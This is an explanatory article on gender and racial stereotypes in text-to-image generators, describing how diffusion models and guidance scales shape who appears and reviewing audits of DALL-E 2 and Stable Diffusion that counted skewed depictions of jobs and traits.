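# Occupational and Racial Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generators: What Audits Found After Release

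## How does a text-to-image generator turn a job title into a person?

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Three of them reached the public within a few months in 2022. OpenAI opened a preview of DALL-E 2 to about 400 people in April, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). In May it began admitting up to 1,000 more a week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and in July it opened a wider beta, according to its product page, *DALL·E 2*. Midjourney, made by a small independent laboratory of the same name, also went into open beta in July. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August and let anyone download the model and run it on their own computer.

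The prompt "a photo of a judge" names a job but no gender, race or nationality, yet the picture shows a particular person. In tests known as audits, researchers and journalists ran such prompts hundreds or thousands of times and counted who appeared. The counts were often lopsided, partly because of how the generators make pictures.

### Learning to remove noise

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models trained on very large numbers of captioned images from the web. Stable Diffusion's training data contained about five billion image-text pairs, according to *Stable Biases*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. For early versions of Stable Diffusion, those pairs came from LAION, a public collection whose mix of men and women strongly influences what the model draws.

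To train the generator, a program adds random noise to an image, from light speckle to complete static, and has a neural network predict the noise. The program measures the error, adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with other images and amounts of noise. A network that can predict the noise in an image can also remove it.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, described the version of this method behind Stable Diffusion. They first compress each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, which makes the computation far cheaper, and they give the network the caption along with the noisy image. In symbols, training minimises the average of

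‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, z_t the compressed image at noise level t, y the caption, τ the text encoder (the part that turns words into numbers) and ε_θ the network's prediction.

The network uses the caption because it improves the prediction. If the caption contains the word "dentist", a pale blur in the middle of the image is more likely to be a white coat. The network can learn to associate dentists with a gender in the same way, without being given any explicit information about it. If most training images with "dentist" in the caption show men, predictions that lean towards male features will have a lower error on average, and training will strengthen that tendency. In the ideal case, the network reproduces the proportions in its training images, so if nine in ten of the dentists pictured are men, nine in ten of the dentists it generates will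 be men too.

### From prompt to picture

To generate a picture, the program removes noise that has no image underneath. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) describes the steps in Stable Diffusion. The text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then generates a small grid of random noise. The network predicts the noise in the grid, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats, commonly for 20 to 50 steps. Finally, a decoder expands the grid into a full-size image.

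The prompt influences the image at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, explains that this mechanism computes how much weight each part of the prompt should have in each region of the emerging image. The word "stethoscope" can therefore affect mainly the area around the neck.

Gender associations can enter before image generation begins. The first versions of Stable Diffusion processed prompts with the text encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to give a caption and the picture it describes similar embeddings, or numerical representations. Wu and colleagues took captions containing "person", replaced that word with "man" or "woman", and measured the similarity of the embeddings, with 1 meaning that two point in the same direction. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral captions were closer to the masculine versions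 (0.931) than to the feminine ones (0.909). The same was true after the denoising steps (0.798 and 0.770) and in the finished images.

These are small differences, and they give no direct measure of how many men will appear. They do suggest that the text encoder is only part of the story. Version 2.0 has a different encoder, and there the gap between the embeddings almost vanishes, at 0.982 against 0.980, yet after denoising it is back to 0.790 against 0.767. (Similarity scores from different stages don't share a scale, so this is a hint and no more.)

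One setting also affects who appears, and most users never touch it. At every step the sampler combines two noise predictions, one made with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

prediction used = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula reduces to the prompt's own prediction. Defaults are higher, at 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 for the newer FLUX.2, because higher values make pictures match their prompts better. But the difference that w multiplies contains everything that distinguishes pictures of mechanics from pictures in general, including maleness. In an idealised case where only gender matters, if the empty prompt gives 50% men and the job prompt at w = 1 gives 70%, each further unit of w multiplies the odds of a man by 7/3. The share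 of men rises to about 84% at w = 2 and about 93% at w = 3.

Real models drift less than this. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated pictures for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2 the share of women for a given occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between the most and least female settings. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages: 34% and 3% are 31 points apart.)

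The drift also favoured men. Kim and colleagues compared low with high guidance for 25 occupations in four wordings each. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance added men in 96.2% of the cases where the US workforce is mostly male, but added women in only 39.6% of the cases where it is mostly female. On Stable Diffusion 3 the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%, so the size of the imbalance depends on the model. They argue that the empty prompt leans female in both models, so subtracting it pushes pictures towards men. The imbalance shrank when they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", which is decent evidence that the empty prompt is a cause.

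### What a neutral prompt leaves open

A sentence can describe a judge without mentioning skin colour, but a photograph of the judge's face has to show a particular skin colour and jaw shape. Each run of the generator starts from one patch of noise and produces one picture, usually of one recognisable sort of person, rather than an average of all the judges in the training data.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, compare a job-title prompt with "a photo of flowers", which also leaves the model to supply details, such as a colour and a background. The model fills in missing details using the random noise it starts from and the patterns it learned in training. The noise means the same prompt can produce a woman on one run and a man on the next, but the learned patterns may make the result a man nine times out of ten.

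Researchers can locate where in the network a generated person's gender is determined. Zaleska and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labeled the faces with a classifier (a program that assigns an image to a category), and then tried to predict those labels from the network's internal activity while the picture was still forming. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, predictions of gender generally worked better from the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, than from the cross-attention layers, where the prompt comes in. This makes sense because the prompts don't specify a gender. Adjusting the activity in two to four of those layers also changed the mix of genders, so the link is more than a correlation.

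Generators seem to determine the person's gender early in the process. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images from identical noise, with "man" in one prompt and "woman" in the other, and inspected the unfinished images. Within the first 10 to 20% of the steps, the difference in layout had reached about 80% of its final size, and the person's gender became recognisable at about the same time. When they ran the early steps on one gender's prompt and then switched to the other, the second prompt's gender appeared in only 50 to 81% of the images in three of the four generators. All of these prompts named a gender, so similar timing for gender-neutral prompts is a plausible inference.

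### How an audit works

Auditors count what appears in a generator's images without examining how the generator works. The method is older than the generators. Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson used it on Google's image search in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), and later audits of generators follow much the same plan. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows the four steps.

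1. Choose the prompts. The auditor wants to know about locksmiths and settles on "a photo of a locksmith".
2. Generate many images. The auditor runs the prompt 100 times, each time from different noise.
3. Label the people. Viewers or a classifier judge that 88 of the figures look like men and 8 like women. Four have their backs to the camera and stay unlabelled.
4. Compare with a baseline, the distribution that the auditor takes as the yardstick. Eight women among 96 labelled people is about 8%. If 20% of working locksmiths are women, the pictures fall 12 points short of the workforce. Against an even split they fall 42 points short.

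The second step needs many pictures because each one is a separate random draw. A generator that matched this workforce exactly would still produce at most one woman in nearly 40% of batches of ten pictures, but it would produce at most eight women in less than 1% of batches of 96. A screenshot of ten male locksmiths is therefore weak evidence.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried several prompt templates, including "a photo of a person working as X", and got similar results from all of them. They chose "a photo of the face of X" because it generally gave clearer faces.

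Labelling images can be difficult even when they are photographs of real people, as Kay and colleagues found. They began with 96 occupations, downloaded the top 100 search results for each in July 2013, and had three paid crowd workers label every image. Only 45 occupations passed their checks. They excluded "firefighter" because so many results were dark silhouettes in uniform that a majority of labellers agreed on just 64% of them, and "hairdresser" because the client was usually in the frame too. They compared the remaining occupations with US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures on who works in each job. The search results were fairly close to those figures but slightly exaggerated stereotypes. An occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its images on average.

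The people in search results are real and have a gender however labellers classify them. But a generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so auditors can report only perceived gender and perceived race, the groups to which a viewer or classifier assigns the face.

What an audit tests depends on how the auditor gets access to the model. An auditor who downloads Stable Diffusion can examine the model alone, while one who uses a company's website tests the model plus whatever the company has built around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* safety document from 2026, for instance, describes classifiers that block some requests before generation starts and a further check on the finished picture. In July 2022 the company had already added a technique to diversify the people in DALL-E 2's images, which it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. An auditor who gets a balanced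 set of firefighters from such a product cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the model or the layer around it produced the balance.

Counting outputs still works when the technology changes, because the four steps require only prompts and pictures. They apply even to the image generation that OpenAI built directly into its GPT-4o model in March 2025, which the *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) presents as a new approach compared with the DALL-E series.

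### What OpenAI disclosed and what outsiders measured

OpenAI disclosed the skew in *DALL·E 2 Preview – Risks and Limitations*, which it published alongside the April 2022 preview. The document's examples included "a builder", which gave men, and "a flight attendant", which gave women. *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem*, a blog post by the AI services company Centific, cites the same pair. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* picked out other examples: "CEO" gave only white-looking men in suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" gave women. OpenAI acknowledged that the system's "outputs sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes" and attributed this to the training data and the way it had trained the model.

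Vox reported that OpenAI's researchers tried filtering sexual content out of the training images, partly to protect women from harm, and found that the model then generated fewer images of women in general.

So OpenAI had disclosed the bias and its direction before most people could use the product. But a handful of sample pictures can't show how often the bias appears, or whether builders and flight attendants are extreme cases or typical ones. OpenAI described the analysis as preliminary. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field had no standard way to measure such bias.

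Outside audits measured the size and breadth of the skew. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared generated images of 43 occupations with BLS data. The share of women came within 5% of the official figure for only eight occupations in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 showed too few women as bus drivers and too many as primary school teachers, which fits the stereotyped pattern of the builder and the flight attendant, but Stable Diffusion went against that pattern by showing too many women as pilots and police officers.

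## What did the first audits of Stable Diffusion find?

The developers of Stable Diffusion warned users about bias, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E 2. CompVis, the research group behind the original model, acknowledged in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that image generators can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases". The group had trained the model mainly on images with English captions, and noted that its output often defaulted to white and Western cultures. The card doesn't include measurements of these biases.

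Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, soon built the Stable Diffusion Explorer, a tool for comparing how the model depicts different professions and how adding an adjective to the prompt changes the images. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Find Stable Diffusion Amplifies Stereotypes*, pointed to an "assertive firefighter" depicted as a white man and a "committed janitor" depicted as a person of colour. Users could easily see the pattern in the Explorer, but they had to count the images themselves.

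Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and eight colleagues released an audit of Stable Diffusion in November 2022 and presented it in June 2023 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg published another that same month, *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*. Newer versions have since replaced the ones they tested, so their figures describe only older models, but the problem has persisted. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data and found women underrepresented in all four, by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points depending on the version.

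### Software developers, nurses and cooks

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* covers ten occupations and ten traits. The researchers inserted each one into the prompt "a photo of the face of…" and generated 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the software's default settings, including the guidance scale.

The researchers labeled the faces in the job images by using CLIP to compare each image with averages of photographs of people who had reported their own gender and race. They then compared the shares of women and of non-white people with BLS figures for 2021. A fifth of the taxi driver images showed a taxi but no driver, so they removed those by hand.

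CLIP labelled 99% of the software developers in the generated images as white, while 56% of software developers in the US identified as white. It labelled every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant in the images as female.

Bad luck in the draw can't explain figures like these. If the model really made one flight attendant in ten a man, a batch of 100 images with no men at all would turn up about once in 38,000 tries. (A batch of this size can't distinguish 0% from 2%, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

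A result of 100% women is more surprising for some jobs than for others, though. Where nine in ten workers are women, a generator that shows only women overstates their share by ten points. The researchers describe women as only a slight majority of flight attendants, so the images of that job left out a large group of men.

The comparison between chefs and cooks is probably the paper's most informative result. Both prepare food, but chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much on average. In the BLS figures, a larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white. The generated images reversed this, with mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs.

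A model that only exaggerated the existing differences between the two workforces would not produce that reversal. Bianchi and colleagues think the model associates whiteness with prestige, which is a reasonable reading. The comparison covers only one pair of jobs, but it is fairly robust to labelling errors, since a classifier that labelled too many faces as white would tend to raise the white share for both jobs.

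The researchers saw a similar tilt elsewhere. Software developers and pilots, who are well paid, leaned further towards white men than the workforce does, and housekeepers leaned further towards non-white women. But ten occupations are too few to establish a rule about pay, and these ten were not a random selection. The researchers needed jobs with BLS data, and they took some from earlier studies of image bias and others because the workforce was already unbalanced. An average over such a list says little about the labour market as a whole. (The list in the appendix has ten jobs but no software developer, so either there were eleven or the list contains a slip.)

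Naik and Nushi's audit found too many women among Stable Diffusion's pilots, the opposite of what Bianchi and colleagues found. This disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the results for any single job. Differences in the prompt wording, model version or labelling could each explain it. Bianchi and colleagues give no figures for the other wordings they tried, so readers can't check how much the wording matters.

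### Faces for "attractive", "poor" and "terrorist"

Prompts that described a person's traits or activity produced stereotyped images. "An attractive person" produced faces close to what the researchers call a "White ideal", with pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. "An emotional person" and "a seductive person" produced white feminine features, and "a person cleaning" produced only feminine-looking faces. "An exotic person" produced darker skin and non-European adornment.

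By contrast, the prompts "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced faces with dark skin and stereotypically Black features. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. "An illegal person" also produced brown faces, which the researchers connect with American ideas about Latin American immigrants. The images for "a happy couple" and "a happy family" appeared to show only couples of a man and a woman.

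Unlike the job results, the trait results mostly come without counts. The researchers describe the images in words and print ten from each set of 100, so a reader can't tell whether 70 of the "thugs" had dark skin or all of them did. The printed images are random samples, however, so they weren't picked as the worst of each batch.

The researchers acknowledge that they selected the prompts to highlight striking cases, and they give two reasons. Research on risk communication suggests that vivid examples move people to act, often more than statistics do. The researchers also wanted to counterbalance the images picked for their beauty that filled the websites where people use these generators.

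Choosing cases this way seems defensible for raising an alarm, but it's a poor way to estimate how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes. The ten cases show that the stereotypes exist and that a plain English prompt can bring them out. Estimating how many of the traits people type have the same effect would require a sample of traits chosen without first looking at the results.

The trait images also cannot be checked against official figures, because the BLS counts nurses but nobody records the skin colour of attractive people. The objection to these images is that the trait has no proper connection with race. Bianchi and colleagues go further and argue that asking for "the face of a poor person" is already harmful, because nobody can read poverty from a face. On that view, even a perfectly balanced set of poor faces would not solve the problem.

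### Asking for the opposite

The researchers also tested prompts that named a group. "A photo of an American man with his car" produced a shiny new car, while the cars of Ethiopian and Iraqi men were broken or in bad condition. The men generated for "an Ethiopian man" often looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce images of war. The paper prints two random examples for each of these prompts, which illustrate the stereotypes more than they measure them.

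Even careful prompting often failed to avoid the stereotype, at least in this version of the model. "A white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. Many of the images for "a white terrorist" had the long beards that the plain "terrorist" prompt had produced. When the researchers asked for an African man with his "fancy house" or his "mansion", the model put him in front of a simple hut or a broken structure. Asking for "a wealthy African man" put him in a suit but did not change the house.

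The model's training on web images doesn't fully explain this last failure, because pictures of the kind requested existed online. A Google image search for "African man and his mansion" returned a picture of an African man in opulent clothing in front of an ornate house.

Adding the broader instruction "from diverse cultures" to the prompt could produce more varied images of software developers and flight attendants, but in 100 images each for "exotic" and "terrorist", the earlier pattern of dark-skinned faces persisted. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the model treats "diverse" as meaning "different from white Americans". That would explain why the phrase did not change the results for these two prompts.

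In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, a policy brief based on the audit, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) concluded that the model "could not disentangle ideas of poverty from Blackness". Part of this has a more mundane explanation. Early Stable Diffusion was bad at combining attributes of any sort, so it probably had trouble combining "white" and "poor" too. CompVis gave a red cube on top of a blue sphere as an example of something the model could not reliably draw.

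General difficulty combining words doesn't explain why the model fell back on the stereotype when it failed in these examples, though. Poor prompt-following and learned stereotypes probably both contributed. The two explanations lead to different expectations about newer models, because better prompt-following would help with "a white poor person" but not with "a poor person", which doesn't specify a race.

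In the brief, Bianchi and colleagues also told policymakers that users can't solve the problem by writing better prompts and that technical fixes have "heavy limitations". The failed counter-prompts support the first claim reasonably well for this version. The second is harder to assess from the same evidence, since the diversity phrase did change the job images, and the researchers found a range of skin tones in DALL-E's job images.

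The last set of prompts asked for household objects, with no people or location mentioned. The researchers used CLIP to see whether each picture was closest to versions made for North America, Asia or Africa. All the backyards were closest to North America, as were 99% of front doors, 99% of armchairs and 96% of kitchens. The brief calls the objects North American in style, which is too strong because Europe was not among the options, and a typically European armchair would probably have counted as North American. The result does show how far the defaults were from the African and Asian versions, and suggests that the skew was not limited to faces.

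### Bloomberg's 5,100 images

According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, Bloomberg's reporters noticed in late 2022 that more and more institutions were using generated images in advertising and entertainment, although hardly anyone outside the companies that made the generators had tested them. So the reporters decided to test Stable Diffusion themselves.

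Nicoletti and Bass chose 14 jobs, seven high-paying and seven low-paying. The high-paying jobs included judge, doctor, lawyer, engineer and chief executive. The low-paying jobs were janitor, dishwasher, fast-food worker, cashier, teacher, social worker and housekeeper. They added three prompts related to crime: "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". They generated 300 images for each of the 17 prompts, three times as many per prompt as Bianchi and colleagues, for a total of 5,100 faces.

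The reporters judged by eye whether each face was a man's, a woman's or ambiguous. For skin colour, they averaged the skin pixels in each face and matched the result to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. They counted three types as lighter and three as darker.

The best-known findings are about women in well-paid jobs. The table converts the percentages in *Stable Biases* into numbers of images to make the gaps easier to picture.

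| Job | Women among 300 generated images | Women expected at the US workforce rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | about 9 (3%) | 102 (34%) |
| Doctor | about 21 (7%) | 117 (39%) |
| Engineer | 1 (0.3%) | 42 (14%) |

With 300 images per job, chance cannot explain the gap. A better objection is that the job figures are American, while Stable Diffusion's training images come from all over the world. Bass raised this herself in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), an interview with both reporters, saying "it's not a perfect comparison". Another country's figures would change the gap but not the number of women in the images, which was only about nine of 300 for judges.

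Across all the images, men outnumbered women by almost three to one. This ratio is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on the choice of prompts. Replacing a few prompts for engineers and drug dealers with prompts for nurses and flight attendants would lower it without any change to the model.

Stable Diffusion overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in only four of the 14 jobs: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker. All four were on the low-paying list. Nicoletti told Marketplace that the model put men with lighter skin in positions of power and women and people with darker skin in low-paying jobs. This summary is fair but a little too simple, since the model did not overrepresent women among janitors, fast-food workers or teachers, who were also on the low-paying list.

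Skin colour also tended to vary with pay. Center for Policing Equity's *Humans are Biased. Generative AI is Even Worse* (2023), a short commentary on the investigation, reports Bloomberg's finding that lighter-skinned people dominated the images for high-paying jobs, while darker skin was more common for fast-food workers and social workers. Bloomberg put the darker-skinned share at 70% for fast-food workers and 68% for social workers. Skin colour is not the same as race, as the reporters pointed out, so these percentages can't simply be subtracted from workforce figures as in the table above.

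For chief executives and lawyers, the mix of skin tones was close to what the US figures would suggest. Most of the images showed light-skinned people, and most people in those jobs are white. The stronger evidence that the model exaggerated differences in skin colour therefore comes from the low-paid jobs, although the well-paid jobs are more informative about women.

The crime prompts produced people with even darker skin. More than 80% of the inmates and more than half of the drug dealers fell into the three darkest skin types. The "terrorists" often had beards and head coverings, much like those that Bianchi and colleagues had generated seven months earlier. In its award entry, Bloomberg summarized these results by writing that, according to Stable Diffusion, men with dark skin are more likely to commit crimes. This slightly overstates the finding, because who becomes an inmate depends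 on policing and courts as well as on who breaks the law.

Sorting jobs into two groups by pay gave the investigation a clear contrast but limited what it could establish. Without jobs in the middle of the pay scale, the reporters could not tell whether the images changed steadily with pay or shifted abruptly between two kinds of job. The groups are also rather mixed. Teachers and social workers usually need a degree, and dishwashers don't, so "low-paying" covers jobs with very different standing. The reporters also tested only one generator, on a short list of jobs.

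Both audits found a larger share of women among the generated housekeepers than among housekeepers in the US workforce. CLIP labelled the images in one audit and reporters labelled them by eye in the other, so an error peculiar to either method is unlikely to explain the shared result.

### Stability AI's reply

Bass told Marketplace that Stability AI had responded by saying that all AI models have inherent biases that reflect their training data. The company also told Bloomberg that releasing its models openly would help others measure bias and work on remedies.

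Stability AI had taken a similar position a month earlier in a statement to Congress, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), which was not a response to either audit. The company wrote that datasets more representative of different cultures, languages and demographics could help reduce the risk of bias, and that it was working to improve its own datasets.

The training data very likely explains part of the skew, but neither audit counted the people in the training images, so neither could check how much. *Stable Biases* introduces Bloomberg's findings by suggesting that Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data, but a comparison with the US workforce can't establish that. Nicoletti argued that the internet is more skewed than the real world. If he is right, a model could reproduce the proportions in its training images and still show a far smaller share of women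 among judges than American courts have.

Bianchi and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion because they could examine its public components. Closed models are harder to examine this way, and early audits may have concentrated on Stable Diffusion partly because it was the easiest generator to study.

In the same statement to Congress, Stability AI compared its models to paintbrushes and Photoshop and wrote that "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material". The evidence supports this claim less well. When asked for the face of a judge, with no gender specified, the model produced an image of a man about 97% of the time. When researchers asked for "a white poor person", most of the images did not match the requested race.

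## Do DALL-E, Midjourney and their successors show the same pattern?

They largely do. Auditors have tested generators from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney, Amazon and several smaller companies, and nearly all the generators draw men for jobs that men dominate and women for jobs that women dominate. The products differ more on jobs that men and women hold in similar numbers. In a 2025 test of 25 such jobs, one product drew 24 men and another drew ten.

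The early evidence about OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is contradictory. A very large audit in 2023 found its images less diverse than Stable Diffusion's. A few months earlier, Bianchi and colleagues had seen a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features in its job images.

### Measuring diversity without labelling faces

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, compared DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. They took 150 occupations from the BLS and put each into the prompt "Photo portrait of a…", once by itself and once with each of 20 adjectives, such as "compassionate" or "stubborn". That makes 3,150 prompts. Ten images per prompt from three systems come to 94,500, and a set of 2,040 reference images brings the total to 96,540. (The version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists 146 professions.)

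The team compared images with other images in five steps rather than labeling faces, because a classifier's fixed categories would have introduced assumptions into the result.

1. Make reference images. The prompts followed the pattern "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", with 17 options for ethnicity and four for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person"). The 68 combinations, at ten images each from three systems, gave 2,040 images.
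2. Turn every image into a list of numbers. The team used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it what word best describes the person's appearance, but instead of the answer they kept the numbers that the model computes from the question and the picture together. These numbers reflect the person more than the background.
3. Group similar images. The program starts with every reference image in a group of its own. It merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread, and repeats this until 24 groups remain. The team also tried 12 and 48.
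4. Look up which prompts ended up in each group. In one group, most prompts had asked for a man or had left the gender open, and the commonest ethnicity terms were "Caucasian" and "White". Nobody had set out to create a group for white men.
5. Assign the job images. The program puts each picture of a plumber or a nurse into the group whose centre is nearest, and the team counts how many land where.

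Among 210 images of a "laboratory technician" from each system, the white-man group was about twice as common in DALL-E 2's as in Stable Diffusion's. One of the other groups came mostly from prompts for Black or multiracial women and non-binary people, and none of DALL-E 2's technicians fell into it.

An image belongs to the white-man group if it resembles what these systems produce when someone asks for a white man. This claims less than saying the image shows a white man, and it avoids arguments over individual faces. But the systems' own stereotypes shape the groups. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in the images, so a picture of a Native American accountant in a suit could easily land in another group. That makes a low count for a group like the Native American one hard to interpret. This problem probably affects the groups for white men and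 Black women less.

To put a number on diversity, the team calculated the entropy of each system's images:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of the images that fall into group k. If every image falls into one group, H is 0. With 12 groups, the maximum is about 3.58, which a system reaches when it fills all of them equally. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally full groups that would have the same diversity, which is easier to picture. The table uses the 12-group version, and its third row is calculated from the second.

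| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy when the prompts varied gender and ethnicity | 3.40 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Entropy when the prompts named a job | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.36 |
| Equally full groups with the same diversity as the job images | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Job images in the mostly white-man group | 47.1% | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| Job images in the mostly Black-woman group | 3.9% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

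All three systems produced about equally varied images when the prompts specified different genders and ethnicities. DALL-E 2 could evidently draw many kinds of people, but it rarely did when the prompt didn't specify gender or ethnicity.

The team also checked the ranking by running a captioning program over the job images and counting gendered words. Among captions with such a word, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women make up 47% of the workers in these jobs on average. Captioning programs have their own biases, so the ranking, which was the same under both methods, is more reliable than any single percentage.

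DALL-E 2 also leaned towards men in nearly every job, including those that most people would associate with women, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed the stereotype and made receptionists and dental assistants almost uniformly female. Luccioni and colleagues sorted the professions into five bands by the share of women in the US workforce, then counted how many of each model's images fell into groups where "woman" was a leading term. In the most female band, where women are 87% of workers, 83% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images fell into those groups, compared with 56% of DALL-E 2's. In the middle band, where women are 47% of workers, the figures were 32% and 6%.

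Race also varied little across professions in DALL-E 2's images. The team grouped professions into bands by their share of Black workers, which rose from 4.7% in the lowest band to 22.1% in the highest. In every band, between 3.4% and 5.3% of the images fell into the groups associated with Black people. For "CEO" and "director", more than 97% of the images fell into the group made up mostly of white men, although women hold 29% of CEO jobs and 40% of director jobs.

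Adjectives in the prompt affected DALL-E 2's images less than Stable Diffusion's. When the prompt included "compassionate", 36% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images fell into groups where "man" was the top gender term, compared with 76% of DALL-E 2's.

Twenty of every 21 prompts behind these averages contained an adjective, and the researchers had chosen the adjectives because job advertisements use them in gendered ways. The averages therefore mostly reflect prompts like "an ambitious plumber" and "a gentle plumber", rather than "a plumber". All three systems received the same prompts, though, so this doesn't affect their ranking.

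The team also ran the test on 11 other popular models built from Stable Diffusion. In the middle band, 61% of DreamShaper's images fell into the groups associated with women, well above the workforce share. Yet in the band with the most Black workers, under 4% of its images fell into the groups associated with Black people. A generator that looks balanced on gender can be badly skewed on race, so there is good reason to distrust audits that report only one of the two.

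### The conflict over DALL-E 2

Naik and Nushi also got lopsided results from DALL-E 2. They kept 50 images of people for each occupation and had three crowd workers judge the gender, race and age of each person, accepting any answer that at least two gave. DALL-E 2 generated almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers. In 72% of the occupations it generated no Black people, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion.

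The same audit measured age, which most other audits ignore. At least 78% of DALL-E 2's chief executives and truck drivers looked between 40 and 60, and its typical chief executive was a man. At least 96% of its nurses and receptionists looked between 18 and 40.

The share of women in the images for each job still correlated closely with their share of the workforce, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. A high correlation shows that a model puts jobs in roughly the right order from most male to most female, even if it greatly exaggerates the gender imbalance in many of them.

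A third comparison found a similar racial pattern. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that Black people made up 2% of the people in DALL-E 2's occupational portraits, the lowest share of three generators, compared with 12.6% of US workers.

Bianchi and colleagues, however, observed that DALL-E's job images were varied. They credited OpenAI's "guardrails" and guessed that the company had concentrated on occupations because researchers had studied that kind of bias the most. They found many of the old stereotypes outside occupations. Houses next to "an African man" looked simpler and more worn than houses next to "an American man". When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person didn't appear to be leading it.

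The studies' dates don't explain their disagreement well. OpenAI announced its diversity technique in July 2022, before Bianchi and colleagues released their paper that November and before Luccioni and colleagues started their project in early 2023. For the dates to matter, DALL-E 2 would have had to become less diverse again. That's possible, since Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were using the same model from one day to the next, but neither study contains any sign of it.

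A more plausible explanation is that the researchers accessed the model in different ways. Luccioni's team and Naik and Nushi both used OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send prompts to the model. Bianchi and colleagues took their examples from "the first page of results", which sounds like the website. OpenAI said its technique worked "at the system level", which suggests that it was part of the software around the model. A company can run such software on its website but not in its API.

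The third candidate, prompt rewriting, fits with this. Many people suspected that OpenAI was adding words for gender or ethnicity to users' prompts. The company gave no details, but one hint was that some images contained text nobody had asked for, according to a 2022 press report in the AI Incident Database. An observer quoted in the report found this surprising because coherent text rarely appears in an image unless it is in the prompt.

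The API audits allow a rough test of this idea. DALL-E 2 produced about 31,500 job images for Luccioni and colleagues, and 0.1% of them, or roughly 30, fell into the group made up mostly of Black women. If the software had added "Black woman" to even one prompt in a hundred, it would have produced about 315 images of Black women. Some of those would have landed in other groups, but 30 still seems far too few.

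The figures from Naik and Nushi also suggest that little rewriting of this kind was happening on the API. If the software had made 5% of the people in each occupation Black, a batch of 50 images would have contained no Black people about 8% of the time, but DALL-E 2 produced none in 72% of the occupations.

DALL-E's job images might also look varied by luck if there were only a handful, and Bianchi and colleagues give no counts. If each image has a 74% chance of belonging to the white-man group, about 70% of pages with four images will include at least one outside it. But most of the exceptions in Luccioni's data fell into a group made up mainly of white and Latina women, so luck explains mixed genders more easily than a range of skin tones.

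The choice of jobs may also have played a part, because the racial mix in DALL-E 2's images varied by job. Naik and Nushi found that white people fell more than 50% short of their workforce share in its images of nurses, childcare workers, housekeepers and announcers. Someone who looked mainly at jobs like these would have got a better impression of the model's diversity than someone who looked at chief executives.

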